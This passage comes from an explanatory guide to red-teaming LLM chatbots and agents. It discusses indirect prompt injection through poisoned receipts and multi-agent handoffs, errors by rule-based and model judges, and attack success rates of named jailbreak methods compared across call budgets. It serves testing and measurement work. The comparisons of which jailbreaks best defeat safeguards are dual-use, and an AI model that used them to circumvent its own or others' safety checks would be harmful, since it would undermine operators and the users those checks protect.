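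Users also make vague requests, which can make an agent easier to attack. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, *AutoDojo* reached an attack success rate of 66.7% against Gemini 2.5 Flash when the user left the choice of action to the agent, compared with 13.9% when the user specified everything. The bank should therefore test vague requests such as "deal with this receipt" as well as specific ones such as "dispute this £42 payment".

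Long tasks get much less attention than short ones. In the Gray Swan competition, the agent acted for only one turn, and the attacker could not respond to what it did. Debenedetti and colleagues noted that AgentDojo did not cover a user who gives an agent several tasks in a row. A planted instruction could then tell the agent to wait until a later task needed the tool required for the attack. One of Promptfoo's coding plugins looks for delayed harm, such as a scheduled job that would leak data after the test. It finds suspicious code or commands without waiting for the leak, so it can miss a plan that exists only in the agent's memory.

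Tests of several agents working together are even rarer. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes security rules for agents that delegate work to one another, but it uses AgentDojo to measure how the rules affect useful work, and AgentDojo's tasks centre on one agent and its tools. At the bank, one agent might read a poisoned receipt and pass a summary to a second agent that can make payments. The second agent's log would show only a request from a trusted agent. To find the cause, the bank would need a trace that follows the instruction from one agent to the next.

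Simulations also leave out much of what happens in live systems, such as real security settings and unexpected errors. Gray Swan has moved closer to live conditions. It is running a three-week contest with prizes for indirect injections that work against the harnesses companies actually use, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

A successful attack in a live test does real damage. A test on the bank's live chatbot could change a customer's address or send an email that nobody can recall. The bank should run most attacks on a copy of the chatbot connected to dummy services. On the live system, it should use only accounts it owns and actions it can reverse.

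## How a reply is judged a success or a failure

Most red-team test cases leave no record of an agent's actions, such as a tool log showing that it changed an email address. The judge therefore has only the text of the reply, which red-team tools assess with fixed rules or a language model.

### Fixed rules

Some rules search the reply for evidence that an attack worked, such as a made-up password that the tester planted. The search is fast, costs almost nothing and always gives the same result on the same text.

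Many successful attacks leave nothing specific to search for, so tools often look for signs of a refusal and count every other reply as a success. Early versions of PyRIT searched for the word "Sorry", according to *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026), Microsoft's account of how the tool's judges developed.

Such a rule typically errs by matching words without regard to context. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, tested a list of 37 refusal phrases that includes "never" and "is not". If the bank's chatbot told a customer that there had never been a better time to buy the equity fund, this rule would record a refusal. The rule can also record a harmless reply as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase. This happened when a model that was asked for fake news wrote an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and added that it was false.

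### Language models as judges

A model judge usually receives the attack, the reply and a written rubric describing what counts as a failure. The judge returns a verdict or a score, often with an explanation. Unlike a list of phrases, it can recognise a fund recommendation in any wording.

A model judge's errors are less predictable. Microsoft's team noticed that model judges sometimes flagged replies that were off-topic or only sounded dangerous. The judges also missed harmful content surrounded by disclaimers and polite language.

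*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical case. The attack prompt requested two answers to each question, one ordinary and one unrestricted. The target refused in the first answer, then explained in the second how to hide one's tracks online. The judge identified the harmful advice but passed the reply because it treated any refusal as a failed attack. Its written explanation made the mistake easy to find.

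The judgment also depends on what text the judge receives. Wan and colleagues gave OpenAI's moderation service only the reply and found that it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

### What counts as success

Two judges can read a reply correctly and still disagree because they define success differently. Wan and colleagues separate compliance, whether the target did what the attacker asked, from consequence, whether the reply could cause harm. If an attacker asks the bank's chatbot for a stranger's balance and the chatbot makes one up, it has complied but leaked no private data. The bank would want to know both facts, since they point to different repairs.

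Researchers often borrow a judge and accept its definition of harm. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that five developed their own definition and 23 gave none.

To see how much the choice of judge matters, Wan and colleagues ran eight judges on the same 1,040 replies from two older Llama models. On the 520 replies from Llama 3, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while labels by one of the researchers gave 5.0%. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, 918 of which were failed attacks. Such high overall agreement can hide disagreement about most of the successful attacks. Here, the 112 disputed replies included 39 of the 48 that the researcher had labelled as successes.

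The judge that agreed most closely with the researcher's labels was a language model given criteria and asked for a yes-or-no answer. It missed nine successes and counted eight failures as successes.

When a judge gives scores, the attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the cutoff for success. One model judge rated each reply from 1 to 5. The same ratings gave an ASR of 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% when only a score of 5 did.

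### Fujitsu's comparison of four tools in 2024

Brokman and colleagues, at Fujitsu, made an early attempt to measure how often the judges in red-team tools were wrong. They compared garak, Giskard, PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval, a test suite for the security risks of models that write code. They tested Llama 3 8B, Command R, GPT-4o and Mistral Small with more than 5,000 prompts, which they sorted into broad categories.

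| Tool (2024 version) | What it covered, with number of prompts | Main kind of judge |
|---|---|---|
| garak 0.9.0.14 | Jailbreaks (802), gradient-based attacks (41), context and continuation (2,852), harmful code (252) | Matching strings |
| PyRIT 0.2.2, development version | Single-turn jailbreaks (310), conversations (20) | Language model |
| Giskard 2.14.4 | Jailbreaks (90), context and continuation (100) | Language model |
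| CyberSecEval | Insecure or harmful code (757), jailbreaks (251) | Matching patterns in code |

Gradient-based attacks use a model's internal calculations to find text that makes it more likely to comply. "Context and continuation" covers attempts to make a model produce biased, false or otherwise unwanted text.

garak had the widest coverage, although more than 70% of its prompts fell into that one category. Only Giskard adapted its attacks automatically to a description of the application. PyRIT and Giskard could test in languages other than English, and their judges explained their verdicts.

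The researchers labelled 1,045 attacks and replies by hand and compared their labels with the tools' verdicts. garak's judges had the highest error rate, up to 37% in detecting successful attacks. The model judges in PyRIT and Giskard were the most reliable overall.

Some of garak's errors were trivial. One rule looked for a role-play name followed by a colon, so it missed a successful jailbreak when the target left out the colon. In a stranger case, the target correctly refused to explain how to hack a school's computers, but Giskard's judge marked the refusal as a failure because Giskard had generated a requirement that replies include a way for users to report problems.

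These figures are out of date, because all four tools have since changed a great deal. Even for 2024, they probably understate the errors, because the researchers left out replies whose outcome was ambiguous. Some samples were also small; the researchers labelled only 45 PyRIT conversations.

### Fujitsu's study of garak in 2026

In *When Scanners Lie* (2026), Erez, Hofman and colleagues, a second Fujitsu team, examined one tool, garak, in more depth. They ran 25 of its attack categories against Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini, using version 0.13.2, which is several versions behind the current one. They ran each category three times on each model with up to 100 prompts per run, producing about 23,000 pairs of prompts and replies.

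Two judges then labelled each reply. The first was whichever judge garak uses by default for that attack, and 82% of garak's built-in judges were rule-based. The second was Grok-4.1 with a general rubric for attack success. For each category and target, the researchers calculated the disagreement rate:

D = (1/N) × Σ 1[J₁(xᵢ, yᵢ) ≠ J₂(xᵢ, yᵢ)]

N is the number of replies, xᵢ is an attack, yᵢ is the reply to it, and J₁ and J₂ are the two judges' verdicts. The bracket is 1 when the verdicts differ and 0 when they match. If the judges differ on 12 of 100 replies, D is 0.12.

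This measure shows disagreements between judges that the attack success rate (ASR) does not. If two judges each flag six of the 100 replies but flag different ones, the ASR is 6% for both.

Average disagreement exceeded 5% in 22 of the 25 categories and 50% in six of them. It ranged from 1.3% for Continuation to 97% for Misleading, which tests whether a model goes along with false claims.

To determine which judge was right, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, judge the replies in the 22 unstable categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. Measured against GPT-5.2's verdicts, garak's built-in judges were 72% accurate on average and the Grok judge 89%. The table shows the categories with the largest gaps, the category where Grok did worst, and the four where the built-in judge did better.

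| Category | Built-in judge | Grok-4.1 judge |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| MalwareGen (requests for malware) | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Divergence (repetition that may expose training text) | 37.0% | 100.0% |
| Topic (engaging with controversial subjects) | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| Leak Replay (recovering training text) | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| TAP (adaptive jailbreaks) | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| AV Spam Scanning (known malware and spam signatures) | 100.0% | 97.8% |
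| ANSI Escape (control codes for terminals) | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| Mean of all 22 | 72.4% | 89.3% |

The first three categories account for more than 60% of the model judge's advantage. Reversing the verdicts of a yes-or-no judge that is right 2% of the time would make it right 98% of the time. The built-in judge for Misleading therefore probably used a different definition of success from the verifier's, or had a fault in its logic, rather than making random mistakes. The 2024 labels for garak's worst category also came partly from Misleading.

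Rules did best where an exact string determines the result, such as a known malware signature or a missing word from a book. In three of the four categories where the built-in judge beat Grok, it also beat GPT-4o and Phi-4, which the researchers tried as alternative judges. In the fourth, TAP, both of those models beat the built-in judge, so Grok's loss there is due more to Grok than to the merits of rules.

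When both judges have low accuracy, as in Topic, the attack may have no clear criterion for success. Erez and colleagues suggest refining or removing such attacks, since a better judge would not make the criterion clearer.

### How far to trust the verifier

All these accuracy figures depend on GPT-5.2, so Erez and colleagues checked its judgments against 200 human labels. It agreed with 93% of them, but counted ten failed attacks as successful and missed four that had worked.

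With 200 replies, the true agreement could plausibly be between about 89% and 96%. The paper's first author alone supplied all the labels. Seven of the ten false alarms came from Encoding and ANSI Escape, so the 0.3-percentage-point difference between the two judges on ANSI Escape is not meaningful.

The verifier may also be biased towards the Grok judge, because both are language models applying a general rubric and could share the same blind spots. Such a bias could not plausibly explain gaps of 70 or 90 points, but the overall figure of 89% is less certain.

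### Replacing only some judges

Model judges cost money, so the researchers replaced garak's judges one at a time, starting with the category that gained most.

| Judges replaced | Accuracy | Extra cost per scan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | $0 |
| The first few | 81.9% | $0.15 |
| The next group as well | 88.6% | $1.66 |
| 17 | 89.9% | Not given |
| All | 89.3% | $5.25 |

Replacing 17 judges gave results 0.6 percentage points better than replacing all of them. That difference is small, and the researchers chose the order of replacement using the same verdicts they used to measure accuracy, so the best number to replace could easily differ on another scan. There is firmer evidence that a small part of the spending produced nearly all of the improvement.

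Replacing every judge with a model judge would have raised the cost of the whole scan by more than a third. Latent Injection, which hides instructions in long documents, accounted for almost half the text the model judge processed, but judging accuracy on those tests rose by only two points.

### Why a panel of judges may not help

A majority vote among Grok, GPT-4o and Phi-4 was 88.1% accurate, slightly worse than Grok alone. Voting helps less when judges make the same mistakes, as language models often do.

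*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives stronger evidence of shared mistakes. People labelled 6,642 replies that four open-weight models had given to five kinds of attack. The researchers tested four safety judges on a subset that was half harmful and half harmless. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. For some types of request, they were nearly unanimous and usually wrong. On replies that the other three had all misjudged, one judge was right only 17% of the time.

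These results come from hard cases, because people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals. An ordinary scan would include those refusals, which are easy to judge, so every judge would look far more accurate. But a bank reviewing its list of successful attacks also sees only replies that a judge has flagged, so the results on hard cases are the relevant ones.

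*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first. PyRIT's multi-turn attacks stop as soon as the judge reports success, so the bank would have to rerun the attack or have someone read the conversation.

### Correcting Promptfoo's judge

Promptfoo uses a language model to judge replies, GPT-5 by default as of May 2026. Promptfoo's *About the Grader* describes two ways to correct this model besides improving the description of the application.

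*Grading guidance* is a written instruction for one plugin that overrides the default criteria where the two conflict. Promptfoo's example, like the bank's investment policy, distinguishes facts about funds from advice to buy or sell them.

*Grading examples* are sample replies, each with a verdict, a score and a reason. Users can apply them to every plugin or to one. They are useful for cases that a general instruction doesn't cover. For example, a bank's chatbot could say that a fund had beaten its rivals for ten years and would close to new customers on Friday. Both statements might be true, but together they amount to a sales pitch, so the bank could add that reply as an example of a failure.

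The samples in Promptfoo's documentation include a short apology and refusal, marked as a pass. A judge given this sample may put too much weight on the apology. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites an experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. The bank could add a matching sample, marked as a failure, in which the chatbot apologises and then reveals the balance.

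Promptfoo users can also change individual verdicts by hand. The instructions, *Preventing False Positives*, use "false positive" for any wrong verdict, whether a pass or a failure, while most writers on security use it only for false alarms.

### Measuring a judge against human labels

PyRIT lets users test a judge before they rely on it. Members of Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside experts wrote and labelled several hundred pairs of prompts and replies, and the software compares a judge's verdicts with those labels. By default, Microsoft has the judge score each reply three times, which also shows how consistent it is. Two of the resulting measures matter most:

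precision = real successes that the judge flags / all replies that the judge flags

recall = real successes that the judge flags / all real successes

Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* listed ten tested configurations in May 2026, the best of them 83% accurate. Two judges based on GPT-4o show the trade-off:

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts everything except a refusal as a success | 83.3% | 75.9% | 95.8% |
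| Asks whether the reply achieved the attacker's goal | 81.3% | 88.7% | 70.2% |

Their accuracy is similar, but the first misses about 4% of successes, compared with 30% for the second. The first looks better for finding weaknesses, provided that somebody reads the replies it flags.

The bank might have to read many flagged replies. The figures imply that about 48% of Microsoft's labelled replies were successes, and that the first judge wrongly flagged about 28% of the others. If the bank collected 1,000 replies, 50 of them real successes, the first judge would flag about 318 at the same rates, including 48 real successes. The second would flag about 114, including 35 real successes. The bank might see fewer false alarms, because Microsoft's labelled replies may be harder to judge than a typical refusal. Even so, precision measured on a balanced dataset is a poor guide to precision on a chatbot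 that resists most attacks.

PyRIT treats a judge with a new model, prompt or temperature as a different judge, with its own results. This is sensible because two versions of the goal-checking judge with the same model and temperature were 81% and 74% accurate. The bank can also supply its own labelled replies, which would test the judge on the 120-day limit and the ban on investment advice.

garak's maintainers now grade their own detectors too. As of August 2026, garak ranked them by F1, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low, and called a score above 0.8 excellent. Some detectors had no score yet, and some of the labels came from language models, so a good grade may partly reflect agreement between models.

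### Tuning a judge until the failures disappear

Promptfoo advises users to add grading examples as they inspect their reports, and says that a few well-chosen ones quickly improve grading. The advice is reasonable, but following it can make the judge more lenient over several rounds. People mostly inspect failures, because failures hold up a release, and each one they overturn becomes an example of a pass. Few people read the passes, so successful attacks that the judge missed rarely become examples of failures. The reported ASR can then fall even though nobody has changed the chatbot.

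Accuracy alone may not expose the problem. Suppose the bank labels 200 replies, of which 40 are real failures by the chatbot, and tests its judge before and after tuning:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures caught | 36 | 28 |
| Real failures missed | 4 | 12 |
| Acceptable replies flagged | 24 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 86% | 92% |
| Reported ASR (true rate 20%) | 30% | 16% |

The tuned judge is more accurate but misses three times as many failures. A manager who saw only the last two rows might conclude that both the judge and the chatbot had improved.

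The bank can guard against this by writing down its criterion before anyone reads the results, and by keeping a set of labelled replies that nobody uses for tuning. It should measure both recall and accuracy on that set. Whenever it changes the judge, it should rejudge the stored replies from the previous scan to distinguish changes in the judge from changes in the chatbot. Ideally, the people who label the replies should not be the ones waiting for permission to release the chatbot.

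The bank also needs to read a random sample of the passes. If it reads 50 and finds no mistakes, up to about 6% of all passes could still be wrong, or as many as 24 missed attacks in a scan with 400 passes.

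## What an attack success rate can be compared with

Suppose the bank's chatbot has an attack success rate (ASR) of 6%, and a supplier advertises another with an ASR of 3%. Even if both judges were perfect, the bank could not yet conclude that the second chatbot is safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2025) sets out when such a conclusion is justified. *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (2024), an earlier workshop paper from the same project, advised generally against comparing ASRs across time, settings or systems.

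### Two conditions

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate, like a survival rate in a clinical trial. If 65% of patients survived on a new drug and 40% on the old one, doctors would use those rates to predict how future patients will do. But if the researchers counted survivors after two years for the new drug and after three for the old one, the comparison would be unfair however many patients took part.

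The paper's first condition, *conceptual coherence*, is that the two ASRs estimate quantities that make sense to compare. To define each quantity, a tester has to state what counts as success, which goals attackers have, and what they can do, including how many tries they get. The second condition, *measurement validity*, is that the test measures that quantity. The prompts have to represent the attackers' goals, and the judge has to apply the stated criterion. A confidence interval cannot correct for a failure of either condition, because it accounts only for random sampling error.

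The bank's 6% and the supplier's 3% could both be correct but measure different things, in which case the bank would learn nothing from the difference. The bank's figure might be the share of attempts to get another customer's data that succeed within ten messages, while the supplier's might be the share of general harmful requests that its chatbot answers on the first try.

The name "attack success rate" can mislead, because in most jailbreak research it means the share of goals the attacker achieves, not the share of attacks that work. An attacker who needs 40 messages to get one forbidden answer has a success rate of 100% counting by goal and 2.5% counting by message.

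### The number of tries

Huang and colleagues published a jailbreak in 2023 that leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. They reported an ASR of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG, an older attack that adds a computed string of characters to the request. But for each request, their method collected 392 replies, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while GCG got only one reply.

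If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is:

success within K tries = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* works this out for an attack that succeeds 1% of the time:

| Tries | Reported ASR |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 392 | 98.0% |

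Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 100 harmful requests and two Llama 2 models. With one try per request, the ASR stayed near 20% under nearly all the settings. With 49 tries, it rose as the settings became more random. Randomness made some requests less likely to succeed, but it raised many others from almost no chance of success to a small one, and 49 tries are enough for a small chance to produce a success.

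They also sent the plain requests from another study to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, using a setting that made its replies very random, and got at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in that study had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but repeating the plain requests clearly achieved most of the best jailbreak's success rate. Anyone presenting a new attack should therefore show that it succeeds more often than repetition with the same number of tries.

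The formula applies to one request at a time, and some requests succeed more often than others. Suppose 100 requests have an average success rate of 1% on a single try. If each succeeds 1% of the time, 392 tries per request give an ASR of 98%. If one request always succeeds and the other 99 never do, 392 tries per request still give 1%. The single-try average alone is therefore not enough to predict what a persistent attacker could achieve. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the success probability varies between requests. From 100 samples, its method predicted the ASR at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

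Adaptive attacks break the assumption of independence as well, because the attacker model writes each message in the light of earlier failures. The general formula is:

success within K tries = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_K)

Here p_k is the chance that try k succeeds if all the earlier ones failed. If the chance is 1% on the first try and, because the attacker model learns from it, 5% on each of the next four, the ASR after five tries is about 19%. Five independent tries at 1% would give 4.9%. The chance can also fall, for example when the attacker model stops producing new approaches or the target retains its earlier refusals. A tester can't calculate an adaptive attack's ASR at 50 tries from its ASR at one, and has to measure it.

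### Eleven attacks on equal terms

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 published jailbreaks by allowing each up to 100 calls to the target per request, stopping at the first success. It used calls as the measure because every attack has to make them, a tester can count them, and companies limit or suspend accounts that send many hostile requests. Every reply counted as a call, including refusals and replies that an attack used only for practice.

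Eight of the attacks can keep producing new prompts. The table shows their average attack success rate (ASR) on 100 harmful requests across five targets: two Llama 3.1 models, two of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models and GPT-4o.

| Attack | How it produces prompts | 1 call | 5 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | A model rewrites the request and places it inside another task | 40.4% | 83.8% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
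| Best-of-N | Random changes to the characters, with no attacker model | 9.2% | 27.2% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | Builds a varied archive of attacks and reuses what worked | 2.2% | 24.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |
| TAP | Branches and prunes | 16.4% | 36.4% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Learns strategies from earlier replies | 6.8% | 26.6% | 44.6% | 60.6% |
| PAIR | Revises one prompt repeatedly | 0.8% | 29.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |
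| AutoDAN | Mutates and recombines prompts | 2.0% | 10.0% | 33.8% | 44.2% |
| GPTFuzzer | Mutates known jailbreaks | 5.6% | 17.4% | 30.2% | 39.8% |

ReNeLLM ranked first at every call budget, but the order of the other attacks changed with the budget. PAIR was last with one call, third with five and sixth with 100. TAP was well ahead of Best-of-N with few calls, level with it at 30 and behind it at 100. By choosing the budget, a researcher could truthfully report either TAP or Best-of-N as the better attack.

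The other three attacks use fixed templates, so extra calls don't raise their success rates. One of them, CodeAttack, has eight templates, which together obtained harmful replies to 91.2% of the requests. That is more than any attack in the table except ReNeLLM achieved in 100 calls.

Attacks that make the same number of calls to the target can differ in cost because they may make different numbers of calls to an attacker model. To reach an ASR of 60% on Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM needed one call to the target and an average of 17.5 calls to the attacker model per request, whereas PAIR needed a budget of 13 target calls and an average of 7.1 attacker calls. PAIR would be cheaper for a bank testing its own chatbot with a paid attacker model, while ReNeLLM would suit a criminal who wants to limit calls to the target for fear of losing an account.

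The ranking of attack methods also depends on the target model. In a second test, with 20 calls and a stricter judge, ReNeLLM beat TAP on Gemini 3.1 Pro by 54% to 12% but lost on GPT-5 (31% to 50%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (21% to 43%). Changing the attacker model mattered less for most methods. AutoDAN was an exception: its average success rate on another set of requests rose from 27.7% to 49.0% when He and colleagues replaced one small open-weight attacker model with another.

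This is good evidence that rankings depend on the budget, but weaker evidence about which attack is best. He et al. used the same judge for all 11 attacks in the main comparison, and their margins of error don't account for the judge's mistakes or for variation between repeated runs. Replies to an attack that hides a request inside code or a story may be harder to judge than replies to a direct request. The study also left out attacks that unfold over a conversation, such as Crescendo.

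### The choice of requests

The 17-method study that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined used 160 supposedly forbidden requests in 16 categories based on AI companies' usage policies. Between 31% and 52% of the requests were counted as successes without any jailbreak, depending on the model, and the figure reached 80–94% in some categories. Many of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so these high rates don't necessarily mean that the models were very unsafe.

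Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. Complying with one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Many asked only whether the model *could* do something. When asked about phone scripts for a political campaign, Llama 3 gave a generic greeting with blanks for the candidate's name and office. The original study reported ASRs above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and contrasted them with OpenAI's ban on political activities, but these requests do not show that the models broke the ban that often.

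Comparisons between categories have a similar problem, because nobody has matched the difficulty of the requests. If the bank's investment attacks are blunt and its disputes attacks are subtle, a higher ASR for disputes could come from the subtler attacks rather than from the chatbot following that rule less reliably. The bank could compare the two if it drew both sets from real customer conversations, but it would then measure how often each rule fails in ordinary use.

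Promptfoo recommends first running the requests without any attack strategy. If many count as successes, the requests or the judge's criterion may be flawed. Promptfoo also advises readers of a published attack success rate to look for the number of tries, the policy that defines harm and the judge's error rates.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge's mistakes can make two equally safe systems look different. Let a be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge flags (its recall), and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags. On average:

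observed ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems really succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two:

- System A: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46%
- System B: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60%

System B looks 14 percentage points worse, and the judge's accuracy gives no hint of the problem.

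Judges make different mistakes on different models. Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose results Chouldechova and colleagues cite, noticed that their judges often mistook one kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In another of their tests, Claude Haiku looked safer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge (ASRs of 24% and 40%) but less safe under a ChatGPT judge (64% and 36%).

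If the bank knows the judge's error rates, it can solve the equation for the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This method turns both 46% and 60% back into 50%. It dates from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it and provides a confidence interval for the result.

Correcting for the judge's error rates also removes the false improvement in the earlier example, where the bank tuned the judge until failures disappeared. Before tuning, the judge had a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 15%, and gave an ASR of 30%. Afterwards, it had a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 2.5%, and gave an ASR of 16%. Both sets of figures must give the same true rate, 20%, because the bank measured the error rates on the same replies.

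On a new scan, the judge's error rates are only estimates. Suppose the bank uses the untuned judge on 400 new replies and gets an ASR of 24%. The corrected rate is (0.24 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 12%. With error rates estimated from only 200 labelled replies, the 95% interval from Lee and colleagues' formula runs from about 3% to 21%, so the bank could not be sure the chatbot had improved on the earlier 20%.

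*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states the correction's most basic requirement, that the TPR must exceed the FPR, since otherwise the judge is no better than guessing. In practice, the difference should be large, because the formula divides by it. An error of one percentage point in the observed ASR changes the corrected ASR by 1.3 points if the difference is 0.75, and by 10 points if it is 0.1.

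The error rates must also come from replies similar to those in the scan. If the bank measured them on unusually difficult replies, the FPR will be too high for a scan full of plain refusals. An observed ASR of 10% with an FPR of 15% would give a true rate of about −7%, which is impossible and suggests that the FPR does not fit the scan. If a scan allows several tries, the bank needs the error rates for the whole series, because each extra reply gives the judge another chance to mark a failed attack as a success.

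Using the same judge error rates for two models is particularly risky. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had a model judge answers to biology exam questions. The difference between the judge's TPR and FPR was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In one biology comparison, using the error rates from one model's answers for both models gave a confident but wrong result about which was more accurate. If the bank compares its chatbot with the supplier's, it should label replies from both.

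### New tests each time, or the same ones

Promptfoo's main scan command generates new test cases every time, so a repeated scan can give a different ASR for the same chatbot. The attacker model's later messages, the chatbot's replies and the judge's verdicts can also vary.

*Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports this variation across three runs of a language model's attacks with identical settings, on three targets under two conditions. The standard deviation of the ASR ranged from 0 to 11.5 percentage points and averaged 7.1. At that average, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about ten points, so a ten-point improvement could easily be chance. The reported averages are consistent with groups of only six to ten tasks, in which one task changes the ASR by 10 to 17 points. The main experiment had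 320 tasks per model, so its overall results should be much steadier.

The choice of attacker model can change an attack success rate by more than chance would. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs of AI attackers against one deliberately weak system. Gemini Flash-Lite fully exploited it in 85% of its runs and a Qwen model in 25%. Claude's rate was artificially low because the software did not retry when Anthropic's service was overloaded. A bank that scanned its chatbot during such an overload might wrongly conclude that the chatbot had become safer.

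A suite of fixed items removes one source of variation by giving every system the same questions, but other choices can still change a score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* lists many of them, including the instructions around each question and the company that hosts the model. Suites also change over time. According to Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time*, each of the ready-made tests for the UK AI Security Institute's framework has a version number that goes up when a change could affect scores. In February 2026, one suite of machine-learning tasks raised its time limit to six minutes, so a newer model might score higher simply because it had more time. Inspect Evals recommends running either the old model on the new version or the new model on the old one.

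Red-team tools offer less help with comparing scores. garak prints a checksum with its overall score, and two runs with different checksums are not comparable. Its relative scores can also change when the maintainers update the reference models, even if the target and its replies stay the same.

### Comparing two releases

To find out whether a new release of its chatbot is safer, the bank should keep everything else about the test the same:

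| Keep the same | What to save | What could otherwise change the ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | The generated file, with goals and criteria | Easier or harder attacks |
| Attacker model | Exact version, instructions and settings | A stronger attacker, or one that refuses more often |
| Judge | Exact version, criteria and examples | A stricter or more lenient judge |
| Tool | Version number and configuration | New attacks or different defaults |
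| Budget | Tries, turns and the rule for stopping | More chances to succeed |

Promptfoo's instructions recommend reusing the generated file for "apples-to-apples" runs. Its retry feature reruns earlier failures, but as of April 2025 it identified a target by its label. If the bank gave the new release a new label, the software would not find the old release's failures.

Saved records are not always enough, because a company that hosts an attacker model or judge may change or withdraw it. The safest method is to keep a copy of the old release and test both releases at the same time. The bank can then also compare the results case by case. If failures fall from 12 to 8 among 200 cases, the new release may have fixed 4 problems, or fixed all 12 and introduced 8 new ones.

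For adaptive attacks, the bank can keep the goals and the attack procedure the same and run the procedure several times on each release. Jain and colleagues found that saved attacks often fail even on the model they once succeeded against, so replaying only the attacks that succeeded against the old release would favour the new one.

A comparison that uses the same test can still be invalid if developers trained the new release on the saved cases. A fair comparison can also require different tests. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, which requires different prompts in English and French but the same definition of toxicity.

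### Finding a flaw without measuring a rate

These conditions apply only to comparisons of rates. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude red teaming that serves as an "existence proof", which shows that a system can fail in a certain way. A leak of a stranger's payments is such a proof even if the tool wrote new attacks that day, used a large budget or had an unreliable judge. Someone at the bank only has to confirm that the payments are real and that the user had no right to see them.

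The number of tries an attack needs can still affect how the bank fixes the problem. If the attack works once in 392 messages, limiting messages per customer would make it much harder, though a criminal with several accounts could get around that. If it works every time, the bank may need to take the lookup tool offline the same day.

An average across attacks can hide the most effective one. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reproduced 30 published attacks under the same conditions and found that the ASR on a single model could range from 0% to 94%, depending on the attack. A criminal would choose the attack that works 94% of the time, so the bank should fix that weakness first.

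## How capability and safety suites are built

A suite's developer decides in advance most of what a fair comparison depends on, including the questions, the criterion for success and the number of tries. Other people can then run the same test on other models, but any mistakes the developer made will also affect their results.

### Dataset, solver and scorer

Inspect, the open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), organises evaluations into *tasks*. Each task combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer.

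The dataset is usually a table with inputs in one column and correct answers or grading guidance in another. The solver determines how the model gets from the input to its final output. The simplest solver sends the input to the model once and collects the reply. The scorer then assesses the output by comparing text or having a model grade it.

AISI's introductory example, which uses short stories about moved objects, chains three solvers. The first prompts the model to reason step by step, the second collects its answer, and the third has the model criticise and improve that answer. Leaving out the third could change the score even though the model is the same, so comparisons between models in Inspect should use the same solvers.

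For an agent, the solver is a loop in which the model chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. A UK AISI guide gives the example of a capture-the-flag task, a security exercise in which the player searches a computer system for hidden text. The agent gets a command line, a to-do list and three attempts at an answer, and the scorer checks whether the answer includes the hidden text. With only one attempt, the same agent would probably score lower.

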